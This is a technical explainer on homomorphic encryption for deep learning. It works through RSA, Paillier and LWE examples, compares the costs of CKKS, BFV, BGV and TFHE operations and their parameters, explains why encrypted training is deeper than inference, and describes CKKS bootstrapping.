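# The cost of homomorphic encryption in deep learning: why training costs far more than inference, and why the schemes are slow

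## What homomorphic encryption computes and where the trapdoor comes in

Homomorphic encryption (HE) allows computation on data without decrypting them. Someone who holds only ciphertexts (encrypted data) can add or multiply them to get a ciphertext of the sum or product of the original numbers. Ordinary encryption protects a medical record in storage and in transit, but a cloud service has to decrypt the record before analysing it. With HE, the owner encrypts the record, a server that cannot read it runs the analysis, and the owner decrypts the answer. In deep learning, the server either applies a trained neural network to the encrypted data or trains a network on them.

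Kun (2026), in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, reports timings for a small network that detects credit card fraud. On a single processor thread, the network took about 0.5 milliseconds to process an unencrypted input and about 2 seconds to process an encrypted one, roughly 4,000 times as long. Training under encryption takes far longer still. A common explanation for the slowness is public-key cryptography and the trapdoor functions behind it. Judging that explanation requires knowing which steps use the secret key.

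### Four algorithms and three keys

A homomorphic scheme consists of four algorithms. *Post-Quantum Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) sets them out in the usual way:

- Key generation takes a security parameter, which fixes how hard the scheme is to break, and outputs a public key pk, a secret key sk and an evaluation key ek.
- Encryption uses pk to turn a message m into a ciphertext c.
- Evaluation uses ek to turn ciphertexts and a function f into a new ciphertext, which encrypts the value of f on the hidden messages.
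- Decryption uses sk to recover the message from a ciphertext.

The scheme is correct if Dec(sk, Eval(ek, f, c₁, …, cₜ)) = f(m₁, …, mₜ). A correct scheme can still be useless, as Gentry points out in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*. The server could attach a description of f to the untouched ciphertexts and send everything back, leaving the owner to decrypt them and compute f. Gentry therefore also requires compactness, which means that the output ciphertext is no larger than a fresh one and takes no longer to decrypt, however complicated f is.

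Julia Computing's *Machine Learning on Encrypted Data Without Decrypting It* demonstrates the use of evaluation keys in CKKS, a scheme for approximate real numbers and the main one in machine learning. Squaring a two-part CKKS ciphertext produces one with three parts, and the server needs an evaluation key to bring it back to two. Rotation, which shifts the numbers inside a ciphertext, needs its own evaluation key. The data owner makes these keys from the secret key and sends them to the server in advance. They allow the server to compute but not to decrypt. A public key is optional. Joye's *TFHE Public-Key Encryption Revisited* describes TFHE, a scheme for bits and small integers, as natively a private-key scheme, so the same key encrypts and decrypts.

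Addition and multiplication are enough to compute any function that a computer can evaluate in a fixed number of steps. For bits x and y, AND is xy, NOT is 1 − x, and OR is 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), and any circuit can be built from these gates. However, the circuit cannot skip work based on the data. A binary search through t sorted items normally looks at about log t of them. Gentry observes that if the items are encrypted, the server has to process all t, because skipping some would reveal that they were irrelevant. This restriction adds little work to an ordinary neural network layer, which uses every input anyway. A network that saves work by running only some of its parts for each input would lose that saving if the choice depended on encrypted data.

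### A trapdoor function in small numbers

A trapdoor function is easy to compute but hard to invert without a secret piece of information, the trapdoor. Diffie and Hellman (1976) introduced the idea in *New Directions in Cryptography* and compared it to a combination lock, which anyone who knows the combination can open in seconds but which would take a skilled locksmith hours. They had no example of such a function. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman (1978) provided one, now known as RSA, in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*.

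The owner of an RSA key picks two secret primes p and q and publishes their product n together with an exponent e. To encrypt m, the sender raises it to the power e and keeps the remainder on division by n. To decrypt, the owner does the same to the ciphertext with another exponent d, chosen so that e × d leaves remainder 1 on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). Computing d requires p and q, which an outsider could get only by factoring n. For example, if p = 3 and q = 11, then n = 33 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20. Choosing e = 3 gives d = 7, because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves remainder 1 on division by 20.

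In this example, encryption cubes a number and keeps the remainder after division by 33. The encryption of 2 is 2³ = 8, and the encryption of 4 is 31, the remainder of 4³ = 64. A server that sees only 8 and 31 can multiply them to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. This is the encryption of 8, the product of 2 and 4, since 8³ = 512 also leaves 17. The owner decrypts 17 by raising it to the seventh power modulo 33, which gives 8. Multiplication works for all messages because m₁^e × m₂^e = (m₁m₂)^e, where e is the encryption exponent, here 3. Addition fails because 8 + 31 leaves 6, while the encryption of 2 + 4 is 18.

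The server needed no secret for this, because it performed just one multiplication modulo 33, with a number that everybody knows. The owner used the trapdoor at the end, to decrypt the result on their own machine.

Anyone can factor 33, but this textbook form of RSA would be insecure even with larger primes, because its encryption is deterministic and the same message always gives the same ciphertext. An attacker who suspects that a ciphertext hides either "yes" or "no" can encrypt both words with the public key and compare the results with the ciphertext. The modern requirement, semantic security, is that an attacker who picks two messages and receives an encryption of one of them can do no better than guess which it is. No deterministic public-key scheme meets this requirement, so secure schemes mix fresh randomness into every encryption. In today's homomorphic schemes, part of that randomness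 is a small error, called noise, which grows as the server computes.

### Adding without multiplying

Paillier (1999), in *Public-Key Cryptosystems Based on Composite Degree Residuosity Classes*, found a scheme that has such randomness and can add. Its trapdoor is again the factorisation of n. The ciphertext of m is

c = g^m · r^n mod n²,

where g is public and the sender draws r at random each time. Because the arithmetic runs modulo n², a ciphertext takes up twice as many bits as the largest message. Multiplying two ciphertexts gives g^(m₁+m₂) · (r₁r₂)^n, which is a valid encryption of m₁ + m₂. Raising a ciphertext to a known power k gives an encryption of km.

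Paillier's scheme lets a server compute a weighted sum of encrypted numbers. If the server holds encryptions c₁ and c₂ of two inputs m₁ and m₂, and knows the whole-number weights w₁ and w₂, then c₁^w₁ · c₂^w₂ is an encryption of w₁m₁ + w₂m₂. Weighted sums make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. But the server cannot multiply two encrypted numbers, or even square one. To get an encryption of m₁m₂, it would have to raise the ciphertext of m₁ to the power m₂, which requires knowing m₂.

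RSA and Paillier are partially homomorphic, meaning they support one kind of operation, any number of times. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) supports any number of additions and multiplications. Leveled schemes support both operations, but only up to a maximum depth. In the definition given in *How to Construct Quantum FHE, Generically* (2024), key generation takes this maximum depth as an extra input. For the schemes in this field, the depth that matters is multiplicative depth, the largest number of multiplications that follow one another. Computing x⁸ by repeatedly multiplying by x takes seven multiplications in a row, while squaring three times gives the same result at depth three. Someone who knows the whole computation beforehand can choose a leveled scheme with just enough depth, and the fraud detector that Kun timed is shallow enough for this.

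### Gentry's construction and the secret key as a trapdoor

Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos asked in 1978 whether a fully homomorphic scheme could exist. The best partial answers over the next three decades included a scheme by Boneh, Goh and Nissim that could evaluate quadratic formulas, which allow many additions but only one multiplication in a row. Gentry presented the first viable construction in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices* at the STOC conference in 2009, and gave the complete account in a doctoral thesis the same year. Gentry began with a scheme that could handle only shallow circuits, because noise built up until the message could not be recovered. Gentry then added bootstrapping, which reduces the noise in a ciphertext without revealing its content. This showed that fully homomorphic encryption was possible, but Acar, Aksu and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey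 on Homomorphic Encryption Schemes*, still judged the original scheme unrealistic in practice, chiefly because bootstrapping takes so much computation.

Gentry's scheme relies on lattices rather than factoring. A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions. A ciphertext is a lattice point plus a small offset that carries the message. The public and secret keys are two descriptions, or bases, of the same lattice, and only the secret one is good enough to separate the offset from the lattice point. People call such a secret key a trapdoor, in the informal sense that it makes a hard problem easy.

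In lattice cryptography, "trapdoor" can have a stricter meaning. *Trapdoors for Lattices* (Micciancio and Peikert, 2011) uses the term "strong trapdoor" for an object, such as a full basis of short vectors, that lets one invert certain lattice functions outright. Digital signatures and some advanced forms of encryption need a strong trapdoor, and generating and using one was long a bottleneck. Public-key encryption that only has to withstand eavesdroppers doesn't need one and uses random matrices and simple linear functions. Today's FHE schemes are of this simpler kind. They rest on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering a secret from linear equations with small random errors, and their decryption recovers the message without having to recover all the randomness that went into the ciphertext. More generally, one can build public-key encryption from any injective trapdoor function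 (one that never maps two inputs to the same output), but the converse does not always hold (University of Toronto, *Lecture 4*, 2025).

### One small layer, forwards and backwards

A neural network is a chain of layers, and a very small layer is enough to show what a server has to compute. Let it have two inputs x₁ and x₂, two weights w₁ and w₂, a bias b and one output a:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

a = z²

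The squaring is the layer's activation function, the nonlinear step that keeps a stack of layers from being equivalent to a single layer. Real networks use functions such as the sigmoid or softmax, which can't be computed exactly with additions and multiplications alone, so a server working under CKKS has to replace them with polynomials. Inference, the use of a trained network, is one forward pass. The server computes z and a, passes a to the next layer, and repeats this through the last layer. With x = (2, 4), w = (0.5, 0.25) and b = 0, the layer gives z = 2 and a = 4.

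Training starts with the same forward pass, then adds a backward pass and an update step. Suppose the correct output is t = 3. The loss, a measure of the error, is (a − t)² = 1. The backward pass uses the chain rule to compute the derivatives of the loss. The derivative with respect to z is δ = 4(a − t)z = 8, so the derivatives with respect to w₁, w₂ and b are δx₁ = 16, δx₂ = 32 and δ = 8. In the update step, the server subtracts a small multiple of these derivatives from the weights and bias. With a learning rate of 0.001, the weights become 0.484 and 0.218 and the bias becomes −0.008. A second forward pass then gives an output of about 3.36 and a loss of about 0.13. Training repeats this cycle over many examples, often for many thousands of steps.

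Every line of this is addition and multiplication, so a fully homomorphic scheme can in principle compute all of it. But the new weights come from several multiplications in a row, and the next cycle multiplies them again. The depth of training therefore grows with every step, while the depth of inference stops growing at the last layer.

### Who hides what from whom

How much of this arithmetic involves two hidden numbers depends on what the parties want to keep secret.

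In the most common arrangement, a customer encrypts the input and sends it to the model's owner, whose server can read the weights. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, give the example of a doctor who wants a language model to summarise a patient's history without the model's provider learning the contents. Each product wx in the layer above then has one readable factor, so only the squaring of z multiplies two ciphertexts. That operation takes more computation because it requires an evaluation key and the associated processing. Kun's fraud detector uses this arrangement. The customer never receives the weights, although the evaluated ciphertext may carry traces of the function that produced it. Gentry treats the absence of such traces as a separate property, circuit privacy, that schemes do not automatically have.

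A model's owner may also distrust the server, for instance when it is rented from a cloud provider. Then both the input and the weights are encrypted, and every wx becomes a product of two ciphertexts. If the weights and the input belong to different people, a single key pair is not enough, because whoever holds the secret key can decrypt both. They need an arrangement that prevents either from decrypting alone, such as splitting the key between them.

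The third case is encrypted training data. For example, a hospital sends encrypted records and labels, and the server trains a network on them. Even if the initial weights are readable, the first update adds a quantity computed from encrypted data, so the weights are ciphertexts from then on. The server cannot read the trained model or use it for its own purposes. It either sends the encrypted weights back to the hospital or keeps them to answer the hospital's encrypted queries. The server also cannot read the loss, so it cannot stop training when the loss levels off or lower the learning rate when the loss jumps, as someone training on unencrypted data would. The hospital has to fix the number of steps and the learning rates beforehand, or decrypt intermediate results and send instructions during training.

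In all three cases encryption hides the data but does not prove that the server computed correctly. The server in the RSA example could have returned 8 instead of 17. The owner would have decrypted it to 2, a valid number, and had no reason for suspicion. A provider could also run a smaller and cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. Diffie and Hellman separated privacy from authentication and warned that a system designed for privacy will not in general stop someone from combining or repeating old messages. Homomorphic encryption allows meaningful changes to ciphertexts by design. A customer can mix in test queries with known answers, which the server cannot tell from real ones, but this catches only a server that cheats often. Stronger assurance requires a separate proof of the computation, which adds to the server's work.

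## What one encrypted operation costs

In the small layer of the previous section, a processor can compute w₁x₁ with one multiplication instruction if neither number is encrypted. If x₁ is encrypted and w₁ is not, the same product takes from a few hundred to about a hundred million multiplications, depending on the scheme and on how many numbers share a ciphertext. The counts below are in multiplications of 64-bit machine words and leave out the time a server spends moving data to and from memory, which can exceed the time it spends calculating.

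### Paillier: 4,096 bits for one number

Paillier's scheme is a useful starting point because its overhead is easy to calculate. With a 2,048-bit n, every ciphertext takes up 4,096 bits (512 bytes), however small the message. A 32-bit number therefore grows 128-fold when encrypted, and a 64-bit processor has to handle the ciphertext as 64 separate words.

An encrypted addition multiplies two ciphertexts modulo n², usually by Montgomery multiplication, which avoids division. Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025) write out the loop in *Cost-Effective Optimization and Implementation of the CRT-Paillier Decryption Algorithm for Enhanced Performance*. For each of the 64 words of one factor, the processor uses 64 multiplications to form the product with the other factor, one to find which multiple of the modulus to add, and 64 to compute that multiple. One encrypted addition therefore takes 64 × 129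 = 8,256 word multiplications.

To multiply by a readable weight w, the server raises the ciphertext to the power w by repeated squaring. For example, it gets c⁵ by squaring c twice and multiplying by c once. *Fast Plaintext-Ciphertext Matrix Multiplication from Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (Ramapragada and Banerjee, 2025) describes a common version of this method that takes two ciphertext operations per bit of the weight. An 8-bit weight then requires 16 × 8,256, or about 132,000, word multiplications, and a 16-bit weight requires twice as many. The scheme represents a negative weight such as −3 as n − 3, a 2,048-bit exponent that would require 34 million word multiplications. It takes far less work to invert the ciphertext first and then raise it to the power 3.

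A Paillier package on PyPI, the Python package index, lists 7.1 microseconds for one encrypted addition with a 2,048-bit key. At that speed, multiplying an encrypted number by an 8-bit weight takes about 0.11 milliseconds. Each ciphertext holds a single number, so multiplying two 64 × 64 matrices, one of them encrypted, takes 64³ = 262,144 such multiplications, or about half a minute. *Intel Paillier Cryptosystem Library* (Kim and Jin, 2022) presents a library that saves time by using vector instructions to run eight exponentiations side by side, though the number of word multiplications stays the same.

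### LWE and its error

An LWE ciphertext hides a whole number m in a linear equation with a small error:

b = a·s + Δm + e mod q

Here a is a list of n random numbers, the secret key s is another list of n numbers, and a·s is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The scaling factor Δ spreads the possible messages apart, and e is the error. The ciphertext consists of a and b. To decrypt it, the key's owner computes b − a·s, which equals Δm + e, and rounds the result to the nearest multiple of Δ. Without the error, anyone with n ciphertexts of known messages could solve n linear equations for s.

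With q = 1,024 and Δ = 256, the possible messages are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Rounding gives the right answer as long as the error stays below 128, half of Δ. If s = (1, −1) and a = (300, 517), then a·s = −217, which is 807 modulo 1,024. To encrypt m = 1 with an error of 30, the owner computes b = 807 + 256 + 30 = 1,093, which is 69 modulo 1,024. To decrypt, the owner computes 69 − 807 = −738, which is 286 modulo 1,024. The nearest multiple of 256 is 256, so the message is 1.

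The server adds encryptions of 0 to this ciphertext, each also with an error of 30. After three additions the total error is 120, and the owner gets 256 + 120 = 376, which still rounds to 256. A fourth addition brings the value to 406, which rounds to 512, so the owner reads 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 as 2, with no sign that anything went wrong. Real errors can be positive or negative and partly cancel, so the typical error grows with the square root of the number of additions. Multiplying by an unencrypted weight of 5 makes the error five times as large.

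At realistic sizes, LWE takes much less computation than Paillier for small numbers. *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption* (Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues) lists sample parameters for TFHE with n = 841, q = 2⁶⁴ and messages from 0 to 15. With these, a ciphertext is 842 words long, or 6.7 KB. Multiplying it by a small weight takes 842 word multiplications, less than 1% of Paillier's 132,000. Reducing modulo 2⁶⁴ takes no extra work, because 64-bit arithmetic does it automatically. However, the error limits how much the server can compute before it needs bootstrapping, and the ciphertext is about 13,000 times the size of the four-bit message it encrypts.

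### Polynomials, slots and levels

Ring LWE (RLWE) spreads this overhead over many numbers. It uses the same equation, but a, s, m, e and b are now polynomials with N coefficients each. Multiplication follows the rule Xᴺ = −1, which keeps every product to N coefficients. With N = 2, (1 + 2X)(3 + X) = 3 + 7X + 2X², which becomes 1 + 7X because X² = −1. A ciphertext has two polynomials, so it uses 2N numbers to carry N message coefficients, while plain LWE uses n + 1 numbers for each message. The ring structure might in principle help an attacker, but Bossuat and colleagues know of no way to exploit it and estimate the security of RLWE as if it were plain LWE.

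Multiplying two polynomials with N coefficients each, coefficient by coefficient, takes N² multiplications, or about 4.3 billion at N = 65,536. The number-theoretic transform (NTT), a version of the fast Fourier transform for whole numbers modulo a prime, avoids most of this work. As Lam, Lu and colleagues explain in *Efficient FHE-based Privacy-Enhanced Neural Network for AI-as-a-Service*, it turns a polynomial into a list of N values, and multiplying two such lists entry by entry multiplies the polynomials. One transform takes (N/2) × log₂N multiplications, or 524,288 at N = 65,536. Servers keep ciphertexts in transformed form and convert them back only for steps that need the coefficients.

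CKKS encodes up to N/2 real numbers in one of these polynomials, each in its own slot, a technique called packing. Adding or multiplying two polynomials adds or multiplies their numbers slot by slot. Before encryption, CKKS multiplies every number by a scaling factor Δ and rounds the result. With a scale of 1,000, for example, the weight 0.5 becomes 500 and the input 2 becomes 2,000. Their product is 1,000,000, at a scale of 1,000². Rescaling divides this by 1,000 to restore the original scale, giving 1,000, which represents the correct answer, 1.

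CKKS does not separate the error from the message, so the error changes the last digits of the result, much as rounding does in ordinary computer arithmetic. In one sample parameter set from Bossuat and colleagues, a 38-bit scale gives about 22 correct bits.

The modulus in CKKS is a product Q of many primes, most of them close to Δ. Each rescaling divides by one prime and removes it from Q. A ciphertext with 25 primes therefore has 24 levels, meaning that it allows 24 multiplications in a row.

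Splitting Q into primes also keeps the arithmetic fast. Instead of a coefficient with over a thousand bits, the server stores its remainder modulo each prime and works on the remainders separately. With the primes 7 and 11, 5 becomes (5, 5) and 6 becomes (6, 6). Their product, 30, has the remainders (2, 8). The work therefore grows in proportion to the number of primes, whereas the work in Paillier's multi-word multiplication grows with the square of the number of words. A Paillier server can't split n² this way, because the factors of n are the secret key. The key's owner can, and Huang and colleagues use this to speed up decryption. But the factors are large, and splitting would only halve the 8,256 word multiplications.

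### Why more depth needs a larger ring

Each extra level adds a prime to the modulus Q, so deeper computations need a larger Q. The error in a fresh ciphertext stays the same size, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 in most implementations. As Q grows, the error shrinks relative to it, which brings the equations closer to exact and makes attacks easier. Restoring security requires a larger N, and because N is a power of two, each increase must at least double it.

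Bossuat and colleagues estimated the largest modulus for each N at which the best attacks they considered still take at least 2¹²⁸ operations. The limits below are for secret keys whose coefficients are chosen uniformly at random from −1, 0 and 1. The last column divides each limit by 49 bits, the prime size in the example that follows.

| N | CKKS slots | Largest modulus, in bits | 49-bit primes that fit |
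|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 2,048 | 106 | 2 |
| 8,192 | 4,096 | 214 | 4 |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 430 | 8 |
| 32,768 | 16,384 | 868 | 17 |
| 65,536 | 32,768 | 1,747 | 35 |
| 131,072 | 65,536 | 3,523 | 71 |

Not all of these primes provide levels. The last one in the chain has to remain so that the result can be decrypted, and key switching needs an additional modulus P, which counts toward the limit along with Q.

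*ReBoot* (Pirillo and Colombo, 2025) trains a small encrypted network using 24 levels, 16 of them for bootstrapping, and a 49-bit scale. The levels alone require 24 × 49 = 1,176 bits, which exceeds the limit for N = 32,768, so N has to be 65,536. Much smaller jobs can also require doubling N. *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (2025) uses primes of 60, 40, 40, 40, 30 and 30 bits. Their total of 240 bits is 26 over the limit for N = 8,192, so N has to be 16,384. The paper checks this total against an older standard's limit of 438 bits for that N, which better attacks have since reduced to 430.

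*Orion* (2023), which presents a framework for running neural networks under CKKS, gives 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁷ as the common range of N for deep learning.

### The size of a ciphertext

With N = 65,536 and 24 primes of 49 bits, a ciphertext has 2 × 65,536 coefficients of 1,176 bits each, or about 19 MB in total. The ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers, which would take up 131 KB as ordinary 32-bit floats, so encryption makes them roughly 150 times larger. The prime that must remain at the end adds almost another megabyte. Software usually stores each 49-bit remainder in a 64-bit word, which raises the size in memory to about 26 MB.

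Larger settings produce larger ciphertexts. *GME* (2023), which proposes changes to graphics processors for homomorphic encryption, uses a 1,728-bit modulus at the same N and gets 28.3 MB. De Castro, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) arrive at 73.4 MB for N = 131,072 and 35 primes in *Does Fully Homomorphic Encryption Need Compute Acceleration?* A ciphertext shrinks each time the server rescales it, by 0.8 MB in the 19 MB example, so later operations take less computation.

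A full ciphertext of 19 MB uses 588 bytes for each number, close to Paillier's 512. But the ciphertext is the same size when only one slot is used, so a single 4-byte number takes up 19 MB, almost five million times its original size. Every operation on it takes as much computation as an operation on 32,768 numbers. Published times "per input" often divide the total time by the number of inputs that share a ciphertext, but a customer with one input still has to wait the total time.

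### Adding, multiplying and rotating

To add two ciphertexts, the server adds the corresponding remainders in their polynomials. At this size, that takes 2 × 65,536 × 24, or about 3 million, additions. Multiplying a ciphertext by unencrypted numbers, such as a model's weights, is almost as simple. The server encodes the weights as a polynomial, which it can do in advance, and multiplies both halves of the ciphertext by it.

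Rescaling after the multiplication takes far more computation than the multiplication. The server has to divide by a prime and round, which requires the coefficients. It therefore transforms the remainders for that prime back, calculates adjustments to the remainders for all the other primes, and transforms those adjustments forward. Doing this for both polynomials takes 48 transforms. When a server adds up many products, it can rescale once, after the addition.

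Multiplying two ciphertexts (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) is harder. The server wants the product of the two hidden values, b₁ − a₁s and b₂ − a₂s, which is

b₁b₂ − (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s²

To multiply the ciphertexts (b₁, a₁) and (b₂, a₂), the server computes three parts, b₁b₂, a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ and a₁a₂, without knowing the secret key s. The last part is the coefficient of s², and key switching turns it into an ordinary two-part ciphertext. The server does this by multiplying a₁a₂ by encryptions of s² under s, which are in the evaluation key. Direct multiplication would also multiply the error in the key by the huge coefficients of a₁a₂ and ruin the result. The server therefore splits a₁a₂ into a few pieces, called digits, and temporarily works with the larger modulus PQ. Dividing by P at the end shrinks the added error.

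With 24 primes in Q, three digits and eight primes in P, the steps are:

1. Transform a₁a₂ back into coefficients, which takes 24 transforms.
2. Extend each digit from its own eight primes to all 32 and transform the new remainders, which takes 72.
3. Multiply the digits by the evaluation key and add the results. This takes no transforms.
4. Divide the two resulting polynomials by P, which takes 64.

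More digits would allow a smaller P and leave room for more levels, but Bossuat and colleagues note that more digits also make the keys larger and key switching slower. With three digits, one evaluation key takes about 100 MB of memory.

The server needs rotation whenever it combines numbers in different slots, for example to add up the products in a weighted sum. Suppose four slots hold (1, 2, 3, 4). Rotating by two gives (3, 4, 1, 2), and adding this to the original gives (4, 6, 4, 6). Rotating that by one and adding again gives (10, 10, 10, 10). Each round halves the distance, so summing all 32,768 slots takes 15 rotations. Rotating only reorders the values in the two polynomials, but the result is then encrypted under a reordered secret key. The server has to switch it back to the original key, using a separate evaluation key for each rotation distance.

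The table gives estimates for a fresh ciphertext with N = 65,536 and 24 primes. They come from counting the steps above, including the conversions between sets of primes, and assuming that one multiplication modulo a prime takes three word multiplications.

| Operation | Transforms | Word multiplications (estimate) | Per number, all slots in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0 | none, but 3 million additions | 96 additions |
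| Ciphertext × plaintext | 0 | 9 million | 290 |
| Rescaling | 48 | 85 million | 2,600 |
| Ciphertext × ciphertext, with key switching | 160 | 510 million | 16,000 |
| Rotation | 160 | 500 million | 15,000 |

De Castro and colleagues built a model that counts these operations for N = 131,072 and 35 primes. With their parameters, the method used for the table gives 11 to 13% fewer modular multiplications than their model does, which is close enough for planning.

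With rescaling included, multiplying a ciphertext by unencrypted weights takes about 94 million word multiplications, four fifths of them in transforms. Multiplying two ciphertexts takes about 600 million, with a little over half in transforms. Encrypting the weights as well as the inputs therefore makes each multiplication about six times as much work. If all slots are in use, each product with an unencrypted weight takes about 2,900 word multiplications, compared with 132,000 in Paillier for an 8-bit weight. With only one slot in use, the product takes 700 times as many as in Paillier.

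Rotations can easily take more computation than the multiplications. For a weighted sum over all 32,768 slots, the server multiplies once, which takes 94 million word multiplications, and then rotates 15 times, which takes more than 7 billion. Much of the work on encrypted neural networks therefore goes into arranging the numbers to need fewer rotations. Rotating the same ciphertext by several distances takes less computation per rotation, because the server can cut it into digits and extend them just once. In the model of de Castro and colleagues, eight such rotations together take about half as many operations as eight separate ones. This doesn't help in the sum above, where each rotation acts on a new ciphertext.

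### Choosing between CKKS, BFV, BGV and TFHE

BFV and BGV use the same kind of polynomials as CKKS, and their operations take similar amounts of computation, but they compute exactly with integers modulo a number t. BFV puts the message above the error, as in the LWE example. BGV puts it below and makes every error a multiple of t, so the owner can remove the error by dividing by t and keeping the remainder. Bossuat and colleagues used the OpenFHE library to generate sample parameters at N = 16,384, which allow ten levels in BFV, eight in BGV and seven in CKKS. They chose these sets as illustrations and did not optimise them.

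| Scheme | Numbers | Numbers per ciphertext | Activation functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKKS | real, approximate | up to N/2 | polynomials |
| BFV, BGV | integers modulo t, exact | up to N | polynomials |
| TFHE | bits and small integers | usually one | any small lookup table |

Exact integers suit databases and counting better than neural networks. A network's weights are fractions, so BFV and BGV need a scale too, and they have no fast way to reduce it after a multiplication. With t = 65,537 and a scale of 100, the product 0.5 × 2 becomes 50 × 200 = 10,000, which is correct at a scale of 100². Squaring it gives 100,000,000, which exceeds t, so the stored value wraps around to 56,075. At the new scale of 100⁴, the owner would read this as 0.0006 instead of 1. A larger t avoids the overflow but leaves less room for the error.

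TFHE works with small LWE ciphertexts and has fast bootstrapping, which can look up a function in a table while it reduces the error. This lets a server apply ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, without approximating it by a polynomial. However, current libraries offer no practical way to pack many numbers into one ciphertext, so the server has to process them one by one. Storing 32,768 numbers in separate 6.7 KB ciphertexts takes 221 MB, compared with 19 MB in CKKS. Precision is also lower. *Optimizing Encrypted Neural Networks* mentions an earlier TFHE-based design limited to 6-bit messages, while a CKKS-based one supported up to 60 bits.

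CKKS is usually the better choice for layers with thousands of inputs, and is the main scheme in the training work covered later. TFHE is better suited to small models, comparisons, and functions that polynomials approximate badly. Lam and colleagues combine the two approaches, computing weighted sums with approximate LWE ciphertexts and activation functions with lookup tables.

### How a wrong parameter choice shows

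Gouert, Khan and Tsoutsos, in *Optimizing Homomorphic Encryption Parameters for Arbitrary Applications*, call homomorphic encryption notoriously difficult to configure, even for experts. Some mistakes produce no visible symptom, which adds to the difficulty.

If the modulus is too small for the computation, the results are wrong. In BFV, BGV and TFHE, they change suddenly from exact to meaningless, as in the LWE example, and a test with known data normally reveals the error. Rare failures are harder to catch. The TFHE samples that Bossuat and colleagues list have failure probabilities between 2⁻²²⁰ and 2⁻⁴⁰ per bootstrapping. At 2⁻⁴⁰, a job with a trillion bootstrappings would have about one failure on average.

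In CKKS, results lose precision gradually. One cause is a scale that doesn't match the primes. If the scale is 2³⁰ and the primes have 40 bits, squaring gives a scale of 2⁶⁰ and rescaling brings it down to 2²⁰. A second squaring and rescaling leaves a scale of 1, with no digits after the decimal point. *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* uses these settings. They work there if the server encodes its unencrypted weights at a scale of 2⁴⁰ to compensate, but they would fail for repeated squaring.

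A modulus that is too large for N reduces security without affecting the results. Running the 24-level example at N = 32,768 would give correct answers in less than half the time, with ciphertexts half the size, but with less than 128-bit security. It is therefore worth checking N and the total modulus, including P, against the limits above before comparing published running times. Those limits don't apply to sparse keys, in which most coefficients are zero. Many bootstrapping implementations use sparse keys, which need a separate security estimate.

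Sharing the decrypted result of a CKKS computation can also weaken its security, because the numbers still contain the error, which reveals something about the secret key. Li and Micciancio turned this into an attack in 2021, as Bossuat and colleagues recount. The most common defence is to add a much larger random error during decryption, and the scale has to leave enough precision for that.

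## Refreshing ciphertexts by bootstrapping

A ciphertext that has run out of levels still decrypts correctly, but the server can't multiply it further. The data owner could decrypt it, encrypt the result again and send it back (covered in a later section). Bootstrapping lets the server refresh the ciphertext on its own.

### Decryption under encryption

Decryption is a computation, and Gentry realised that a server could carry it out on encrypted data. In the LWE example of the previous section, the ciphertext was a = (300, 517) and b = 69. The server can read these numbers but not the secret key (s₁, s₂), so the owner adds encryptions of s₁ and s₂ to the evaluation keys. The server uses them, working entirely under encryption, to compute 69 − 300s₁ − 517s₂, reduce the result modulo 1,024 and round it to the nearest multiple of 256. This gives a new ciphertext of the message, 1.

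The rounding removes the old error of 30, just as it does when the owner decrypts. The new ciphertext has only the error that the refresh adds, which is the same size no matter how much error the old ciphertext had. Bootstrapping requires a scheme that can evaluate its own decryption and still have capacity for at least one more operation. Gentry had to simplify the original scheme's decryption procedure to meet this requirement.

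The server now holds the secret key encrypted under that same key. Semantic security doesn't cover this case, because it protects messages an attacker could have chosen, and an attacker can't choose a key they don't know. Bootstrapping therefore also assumes circular security, meaning that the scheme stays secure even if attackers see its secret key encrypted under itself. Nobody has proved this from LWE for the schemes discussed here, but there is also no published attack that exploits the encrypted key. The evaluation keys for ordinary CKKS multiplication, which encrypt s² under s, already depend on a similar assumption.

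Gentry also described how to avoid the assumption by encrypting each key under the next one in a chain, but each successive refresh then needs new keys. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the evaluation keys for a typical machine learning job at 10 to 50 GB, so a thousand successive refreshes could need 10 TB of keys or more. In practice, everyone assumes circular security.

### The four steps in CKKS

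CKKS bootstrapping starts from a ciphertext with a single prime q₀ left in its modulus. If nobody reduces modulo q₀, b − a·s equals m + q₀I, where I is a polynomial with small whole-number coefficients. The server has to remove q₀I:

1. It raises the modulus by treating the same a and b as a ciphertext under the full modulus Q. This takes almost no work, but the ciphertext now encrypts m + q₀I instead of m.
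2. It moves the coefficients of this polynomial into slots, because CKKS can only apply functions slot by slot. This is a Fourier transform under encryption, made up of rotations and multiplications by unencrypted numbers.
3. It reduces every slot modulo q₀, approximately, by evaluating a polynomial.
4. It moves the results from the slots back into the coefficients.

*High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (Agulló-Domingo, Pascoe and colleagues, 2026) uses a common variant that does the fourth step first, while the ciphertext is still small and the step takes less work.

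The third step is the hardest because reduction modulo q₀ jumps at regular intervals, while polynomials are continuous. A sine wave with period q₀ can approximate the reduction, because adding multiples of q₀ doesn't change its value and it is almost a straight line near zero. Suppose q₀ = 1,000, the message is 7 and I = 3, so the slot holds 3,007. Then (1,000/2π) × sin(2π × 3,007/1,000) = 6.998, which is close to 7. A message of 100 comes out as 93.5, so the approximation is only accurate for messages much smaller than q₀. Agulló-Domingo and colleagues give 2⁸ to 2¹⁰ as the typical ratio of q₀ to the message, which loses almost 8 to 10 bits of precision.

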